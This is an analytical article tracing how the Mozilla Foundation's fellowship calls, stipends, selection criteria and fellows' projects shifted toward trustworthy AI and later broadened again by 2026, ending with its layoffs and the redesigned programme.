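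The first call after the pause, the Mozilla Foundation's *Call for Senior Fellows*, came out in 2021 for fellowships starting in 2022. The foundation sought experts to help it achieve "a world where trustworthy AI enriches the lives of human beings", and named bias, poor transparency and data governance as the obstacles. It also wanted people interested in how AI relates to social justice movements. The foundation had filled similar posts before, sometimes under the title "Fellows in Residence", but according to its *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Help Fuel the Movement*, this was the first time it had recruited Senior Fellows as a cohort in this form. Six people joined as Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, for up to two years.

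The Mozilla Foundation (2022) then opened its Senior Fellowships in Tech Policy to experts on policy "that supports and promotes trustworthy AI". Policy fellows in 2018 and 2019 could examine any connection between technology and public policy, but Mozilla now wanted policy and regulatory solutions for AI. Its examples still included reforming digital advertising and countering election disinformation, so applicants could propose work on a long-standing internet policy issue if they explained how it related to AI.

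Hanan Elmasu, Mozilla's director of fellowships and awards, said in the 2021 announcement that Senior Fellows would help advance "the internet health movement". Elmasu used a nearly identical sentence in the 2022 announcement, but replaced that phrase with "trustworthy AI".

Scientists lost the most from this change. Mozilla's calls for Senior Fellows, policy fellows and Tech + Society fellows did not include the profile scientists had previously applied under, so a researcher whose only aim was to make science more open no longer had an obvious route into the fellowship.

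### The two calls for 2024

Mozilla kept the two approaches separate in the next round. In December 2023 the Mozilla Foundation (2023) invited up to ten people to join Tech + Society and suggested data protection, digital literacy and online workers' rights as possible subjects. Fellows did not have to work on AI, although Mozilla said that lessons from its AI grantmaking had informed the programme and gave the spread of AI as a reason for supporting civil society. One host managed natural resources in rural India and another analysed government budgets.

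The Senior Fellowships focused entirely on AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Seeking Bold Public Interest Technologists* (2024), published on 28 March, invited up to ten people to spend two years on projects that would lay the groundwork for more trustworthy AI. The call, on the foundation's *Senior Fellows* page, asked applicants to show "deep experience" of work connecting AI with areas such as human rights or climate justice. It also asked for a tightly defined project, strong networks and a commitment to working openly.

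In 2019, Mozilla preferred applicants who worked on AI. By 2024, it required them to work on AI and gave preference to projects that addressed a clear social justice issue and involved communities that technology companies had historically excluded.

Applicants to the 2024 call had to work on AI, but they no longer had to stay within the limits that Mozilla had originally set for its AI work. Mozilla suggested questions about consumer technology and datasets, and about AI in humanitarian aid, health and education, the surveillance of populations and "AI enabled warfare". In 2019, Surman had deliberately left military AI to other organisations.

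### Length and pay

In 2015 an Open Web Fellow received $60,000 over ten months, plus supplements for housing, relocation, health insurance and childcare. The base stipend for researchers and activists was still $60,000 in the 2019 call for hosts, while policy specialists received $90,000. Mozilla adjusted both sums for location. With supplements, fellowships that ended in 2019 cost an average of $117,000 each.

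A second Mozilla Foundation *Senior Fellows* page lists the 2024 terms as $100,000 for each full-time year, plus personal supplements and project money. Fellows could work full time or half time for 12 to 24 months. The full-time stipend was about $8,300 a month, compared with $6,000 for an activist and $9,000 for a policy specialist in 2019, if the 2019 stipends covered the usual ten months. Monthly pay therefore changed less than the length of the commitment. A full-time Senior Fellow could receive $200,000 in stipend over two years, so Mozilla was investing much more in one person's project each time it chose a fellow.

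### How Mozilla chose among applicants

The Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions* for the 2020–2021 round describes the selection procedure. Applicants did not need a degree. They registered and then submitted a full application in English, which a panel of Mozilla staff, partner organisations and outside experts reviewed. Mozilla then interviewed shortlisted candidates, checked their references and, for tracks with hosts, arranged interviews with the hosts.

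The panel used six criteria:

- *Mission driven*: a record of success in the area of the proposed project and a commitment to continuing the work after the fellowship.
- *Collaboration*: a project that would benefit from the advice of people in other fields, and a willingness to work openly.
- *Impact*: significant change with measurable results.
- *Leverage*: an understanding of how one project could change a wider system.
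- *Initiative*: the ability to manage time and money independently.
- *Communication*: an interest in public advocacy and the ability to explain technology to a broad audience.

The first criterion contained the only test of subject matter. Fellows "should align with Mozilla's interests and focus" and be able to use its strengths, such as its open source ethos and large network of contributors. An applicant with an AI project could easily meet this test, since Mozilla's main focus by 2020 was trustworthy AI. But the sentence cannot have required applicants to work on AI, because Mozilla also used it in the Tech + Society call, where the subject was social justice. It is better understood as letting reviewers favour whatever Mozilla cared about at the time.

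Funding moved towards AI even without a formal requirement. Byrd and Rankin found that the share of fellowship and award funding that advanced the AI goal in some way rose from 35% in 2019 to 63% in 2020. When they counted projects only by their primary subject, trustworthy AI received 21% in 2020. The two measures exclude different programmes, but the gap suggests that much of the work counted towards the AI goal was mainly about something else.

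The Senior Fellowships also changed who helped choose fellows. Hosts had picked the semi-finalists for the first Open Web Fellows and still interviewed candidates in 2020. The 2024 Senior Fellows had no hosts, and Mozilla chose them with help from its staff, former fellows and other experts. A civil society group whose priorities differed from Mozilla's, as EDRi's did in 2019, no longer had a formal way to bring in a fellow of its choice through that track.

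## What did the fellows do, and has the agenda lasted?

None of the 25 fellows Mozilla chose in 2018 had a project about AI. After 2019, most of the fellows it recruited for its AI goal worked on AI, while those in Tech + Society mostly did not. By 2026 Mozilla had stopped requiring AI projects and listed AI among several subjects fellows could choose.

### How many projects concerned AI

A project counts as AI work in the table if Mozilla's announcement mentions AI, machine learning, algorithms or automated decisions in describing the fellow's planned work. The fellow's earlier career and the host organization's interests do not count.

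| Cohort | Fellows counted | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 fellows | 25 | 0 |
| 2019–2020 fellows in host organizations | 10 | 6 |
| 2020 Tech + Society | 10 | 1 |
| 2022 Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI | 6 | 3, or 5 with later descriptions |
| 2023 Senior Fellows in Tech Policy | 5 | 2, or 3 with later descriptions |

The 2019–2020 figure covers only the ten fellows in the table, but Matogoro (2019), a fellow in that cohort, put its size at 29. The ten went to host organizations, nine of which had asked for work on AI or automated decisions, so the figure probably overstates AI's share of the whole cohort. In late 2020 the Mozilla Foundation profiled four more fellows without naming their cohort, and two of them worked on AI. Adding them would give 8 out of 14.

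The rule is too strict for 2022. The Mozilla Foundation announced that the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane would audit "canonical datasets" but did not mention that developers use them to train AI. In a longer article later that year, it linked five of the six projects to AI, all except Neema Iyer's work on data stewardship in Africa.

These descriptions all come from Mozilla and are mostly of planned work, so they are better evidence of what Mozilla wanted to support than of how the fellows spent their time.

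The six AI projects of 2019–2020 went well beyond the consumer technology that Surman had wanted to focus on. Harriet Kingaby's project came closest to that focus. She worked with Consumers International on the use of AI to target and personalise advertising, and published the report "AI & Advertising, A Consumer Perspective", according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship and Awards News and Updates*. Francesco Lapenta planned a guide to good practice for AI in financial technology, and Narrira Lemos de Souza studied misinformation in Latin America and the role of automated decisions in it.

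The other three fellows' projects, as the Mozilla Foundation described them, had less to do with consumer products. Petra Molnar investigated AI in migration control. Aurum Linh looked for human rights violations involving machine learning and planned two guides, one to explain litigation to technologists and one for lawyers whose clients AI had harmed. Daniel Leufer set out to identify the most harmful myths about AI and help civil society groups answer them.

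Frederike Kaltheuner, one of the four fellows profiled in late 2020, disagreed with part of Mozilla's approach. She studied systems said to detect people's emotions or sexuality. She wanted to move debate from "fixing" AI, for instance by reducing bias, to problems that AI is "fundamentally ill-equipped to solve". Mozilla was therefore funding a fellow who questioned its plan, which did not call for leaving any system unbuilt.

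In Tech + Society, only Tarcizio Silva's project met the rule. He studied how Brazilian civil society groups respond to the harm algorithms do to minorities. According to the Mozilla Foundation, other fellows in the group taught cybersecurity to human rights defenders in Kenya or helped an Indian women's organisation plan digital training and finance for its 1.7 million members.

### The Senior Fellows of 2022 and 2023

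Mozilla announced six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI in March 2022 and five Senior Fellows in Tech Policy in January 2023. The policy announcement (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) has the wrong year. It is dated Monday, 9 January 2022, but that day was a Sunday, and the announcement describes the Trustworthy AI fellows as already a year into their work.

| Fellow | Project | Main principle |
|---|---|---|
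| Abeba Birhane | Audits of image datasets and photo-cropping tools | Accountability |
| Amber Sinha | Recorded reasons for automated decisions | Accountability |
| Apryl Williams | Racial bias in dating apps | Accountability |
| Lori Regattieri | Social media algorithms and climate disinformation | Accountability |
| Bogdana Rakova | Terms of service that give users more control | Agency |
| Neema Iyer | A guide to shared data stewardship in Africa | Agency |
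| Jasmine McNealy | Effects of AI on rural communities in the United States | Accountability |
| Julia Keserű | Bodily integrity as a basis for regulating technology | Agency |
| Kristophina Shilongo | Recommendations on African data policy | Agency |
| Lucy Purdon | Law reform for online advertising | Accountability |
| Tarcizio Silva | Platform accountability and racial justice in Brazil | Accountability |

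Mozilla did not sort the projects by its two principles, and some fit both. Rakova, an engineer, for example, planned an open source tool called Computational Terms of Service. People normally have to accept a company's terms as they stand. Rakova wanted to add a way for users to raise and settle disputes, which would give them more control and make the company answer complaints.

Sinha, a lawyer who ran India's Centre for Internet and Society, worked on the gap between transparency and explanation that readers of Mozilla's draft paper had pointed out in 2020. He proposed a standard called "post facto adequation", based on the rule in administrative law that public bodies must support their decisions with recorded reasons. If an office used a model to refuse someone a benefit, it would need reasons on file justifying the refusal. If the model could not provide a basis for those reasons, it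 would be unsuitable for the job, however accurate it was on average. Sinha planned to examine where this would be difficult in finance, health, content moderation and the justice system.

Alongside a book on racism in online dating, Williams worked with others on "algorithmic reparation", an approach that starts from existing inequality and allows for scrapping a system as well as adjusting it. Mozilla was already interested in dating apps, and had reported earlier in 2022 that Tinder Plus charged some subscribers up to five times as much as others for the same service.

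The policy fellows had a looser connection to AI, although their call required one. In the announcement, only the descriptions of McNealy's and Silva's projects mention AI. Mozilla later wrote that Keserű would pay particular attention to pending AI regulation. Purdon's work on targeted advertising and Shilongo's on the African Union's data policy would have fitted Mozilla's older internet health theme just as well. Mozilla seems to have accepted a fairly indirect link to AI when it wanted a particular expert.

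### Audits and data governance

Birhane's main project compared two datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which contain about 400 million and two billion pairs of images and captions from the public web, respectively. Developers use such pairs to teach a model which words go with which pictures, so a hateful caption can teach it a hateful association. Comparing a smaller dataset with a larger one can test the hope that more data will dilute the problem.

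Birhane found hateful content in these datasets and concluded that it contributed to bias and negative stereotypes in the models built on them. Mozilla's summary does not give rates of hateful content for the two datasets, so it does not show whether the larger one was better or worse. It also does not describe an experiment that separates the effect of the captions from other causes of bias, such as how engineers build the model.

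Her other study began with a Twitter user who noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool had cut a Black man out of a photo and kept a white man. Such tools predict which part of a picture will attract attention and crop around it. Birhane and her collaborators examined the tools used by Twitter, Apple and Google and found that they consistently favoured white people over Black people and tended to focus on women's bodies rather than their faces. Mozilla had wanted to hold companies accountable for this kind of consumer product.

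The two studies needed different kinds of access. Anyone can feed photos to a cropping tool and look at the results, but Birhane could inspect the LAION datasets only because their makers had published them. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's training data if the company keeps it secret.

Birhane continued to speak publicly about AI after her fellowship, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) noted her appearance in Nature in early 2024. This publicity does not show whether the makers of datasets or cropping tools changed their practices.

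Deborah Raji worked on the tools for such audits. She was already a Senior Fellow when the 2022 cohort arrived, and was piloting Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling Project. An audit tool might send test cases to a system and compare how it treats different groups. If the tool is open source, other people can check the test and repeat it on a new version of the product. Without shared tools, each team has to build its own, and a company can more easily dismiss a bad result as a flaw in the method. Mozilla was still interested in the subject in 2026, when it included auditing tools in its call for fellows, but that doesn't show how many auditors or regulators used what Raji's project produced.

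Anouk Ruhaak worked on data governance through several stages of the fellowship. In 2019–2020 she joined AlgorithmWatch to explore a platform for data donation, in which people voluntarily share their data for research or another public purpose. She also promoted data trusts, the white paper's main example of a new way to manage data. Around the end of 2020 she published a study of data trusts in Germany and under the GDPR, according to the Mozilla Foundation. By March 2022 she was a Senior Fellow in Mozilla's Data Futures Lab.

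Brandi Geurkink, who became a Senior Fellow in Policy in 2022, used data donation more directly against a company. As Mozilla's senior manager of advocacy, she had created YouTube Regrets, which Mozilla calls the largest crowdsourced investigation of YouTube's recommendations. As a fellow, she planned similar projects with communities involved at every stage. Donated data gives outsiders evidence without the platform's cooperation, so it is useful where no law requires disclosure. But volunteers may differ from other users, so donated data is better for showing that a harm occurs than for measuring how common it is.

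### Did the work depend on the fellowship?

Most of these fellows were working on their subjects before Mozilla chose them. Molnar had co-written "Bots at the Gate", a report on automated decisions in Canada's immigration system. Regattieri had finished a doctorate in 2021 on how Twitter users debated the Amazon fires. Williams's book was already in progress, and Silva had written a book on algorithmic racism and held a Tech + Society fellowship.

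Mozilla wanted fellows who were already doing this kind of work. J. Bob Alotta, its vice president of global programs, praised the 2022 fellows for "already working in big and meaningful ways". Mozilla could therefore move its fellowship towards AI quickly by choosing different people rather than changing anyone's interests.

Rakova's tool, Iyer's guide and Linh's two legal guides are the works least likely to have existed without the fellowship, since Mozilla presented them as things the fellows would create during it. For the other work, Mozilla probably provided time, money and a larger audience. Comparing the fellows with similar applicants whom Mozilla turned down would be a much better test of the fellowship's effect.

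The fellowship may also have affected the organisations around the fellows. Karolina Iwańska, a lawyer at the Polish group Panoptykon, used hers to write a report on alternatives to tracking-based advertising. She stayed at Panoptykon to lead its advocacy on the EU's Digital Services Act package and study how social media companies use algorithms to recommend content. Iwańska thought the fellowship had made discussion of tracking more critical, but many campaigners and regulators were also working on the issue.

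Her case also shows a limit of counting projects, because the rule excludes her advertising report even though it led to work on algorithms. The Kenyan data journalist Odanga Madung, whose 2020 project was about helping civil society groups use data, later appeared in a Reuters story on Kenya's demand that TikTok show it was following privacy law.

### Open source returns to the agenda

In early 2024 Mozilla published *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a progress report by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues on its 2020 white paper. The report kept the four original areas of work: industry norms, products, consumers and regulation. It described the least success with consumers, who had started paying attention to AI but still had few mainstream products that gave them a real choice about how to use it.

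The main change concerned open source, which had been on Surman's shortlist in 2019 but had not become one of the two principles. Surman and colleagues now called open source and broad market access "key ingredients" for agency and accountability. They argued that leading companies had stopped publishing their research and instead sold access to closed models, while large technology firms invested in newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This made it harder for researchers and regulators to examine AI and for smaller developers to offer alternatives.

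Birhane's dataset audit supports the part of this argument about scrutiny, but the part about safety is weaker. Critics had warned that criminals and others could misuse powerful open models, and Surman and colleagues replied that people can misuse closed models too. That is true, but a company can cut off a customer who abuses a closed model, which is impossible with a model that people have already downloaded. Surman and colleagues do concede in the report that open source alone will not solve AI's problems.

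Mozilla's own technical role was modest in 2019, but it also grew. By 2024, Mozilla was investing in AI products and startups alongside its campaigns and fellowships.

Surman, now Mozilla's president, has since made open source central to his case. In *Mozilla President*, a June opinion piece for Fortune, Surman (2026) argued that the most important questions about AI are who controls its infrastructure and what values it protects. He pointed to the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed governments and companies elsewhere. He hoped that "middle powers" such as Canada and the EU would build an open source alternative to AI from Silicon Valley and China.

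As evidence of demand, Surman cited a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Open source models' share of the text processed through the service rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. However, developers who use such a service have already chosen to compare models and may not represent the wider market.

The article lists "trustworthy" as one of several qualities that AI should have. Agency and accountability also remain, but Surman now expects them to come mainly from openness. He wrote that being able to look inside a system can make it safe and accountable.

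Two months later, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman gave a more careful account, introducing a framework he had written with researchers and others after a 2024 meeting of more than 40 experts. Under the framework, openness is a matter of degree and is assessed separately for a system's data, code, documentation and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If a company releases the weights but keeps the training data secret, for example, people can run the model but can't do an audit like Birhane's. Under the framework, safety is also assessed for the whole system, including its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. On that view, openness allows scrutiny but does not by itself make a system safe.

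### Job cuts and the 2026 fellowship

The Foundation went through a large reorganisation between the progress report and these articles. Nabiha Syed, who had taken over as executive director, told staff on 30 October 2024 that the advocacy and global programs divisions were no longer part of the organisation. Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) reported a 30% cut. TechSpot put the staff at around 120 before the layoffs, so the cut would be roughly 36 people, though Mozilla declined to give a number.

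A Mozilla spokesman told Engadget (2024) that advocacy was still central to the Foundation's work and that it was rethinking its approach. The end of the global programs division mattered more directly to the fellowship, because Alotta, who led the division, had introduced both the 2022 and 2023 Senior Fellows.

The fellowship survived, but the dedicated AI track seems to have faded. Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* lists eleven "2025 Mozilla Fellows". Ten are in the 2024–2026 Tech + Society cohort, according to the foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship*, and the other is Shilongo, one of the 2023 policy fellows. The list includes no group of Senior Fellows from the March 2024 trustworthy AI call.

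Mozilla then redesigned the programme. Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations*, open from November 2025 to January 2026, offered up to ten places for 12-month projects on two tracks. Embedded Fellows would join a host organization and receive a $75,000 stipend. Independent Fellows, who were expected to have an established reputation, would choose their own project and receive $100,000. Each fellow would also get $25,000 for project costs.

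The call does not use the term "trustworthy AI". In it, Mozilla suggests six subjects: privacy, auditing AI systems, climate justice, creators' rights, community control of data and AI, and open internet infrastructure. AI is central to one of these and part of another, and Mozilla also invited nominations outside all six. The five review criteria cover the project, values, impact, leadership and the candidate's fit with the track, and none of them requires work on AI.

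Requests from the host organizations confirm the change. In 2019, nine of the ten hosts wanted help with AI or automated decisions, while in 2026 one of the seven made AI its main subject. That host, Baraza Media Lab in Kenya, wanted a fellow to study AI's effect on African journalism. A Brazilian group planned to track police violence with automated language analysis, but as a tool rather than an object of study. The others asked for work on surveillance, digital infrastructure, trade unions' data, the security of investigators' tools and quantum computing.

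Trustworthy AI therefore no longer governs selection for the fellowship, which leaves fellows a wider choice, but Mozilla still applies an AI requirement to a particular round of grants. *Good tech needs more runway* (Mozilla Foundation, 2025) announced an Incubator to help technology projects survive beyond the prototype stage and promised $1 million to ten projects on AI and democracy. The 2026 call listed "Fit with the Democracy x AI theme" among its selection criteria, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026).

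Mozilla said it would name the 2026 fellows in June, but its fellowship page lists no cohort after 2025. The call did not require applicants to propose an AI project, and the share who did is unknown.
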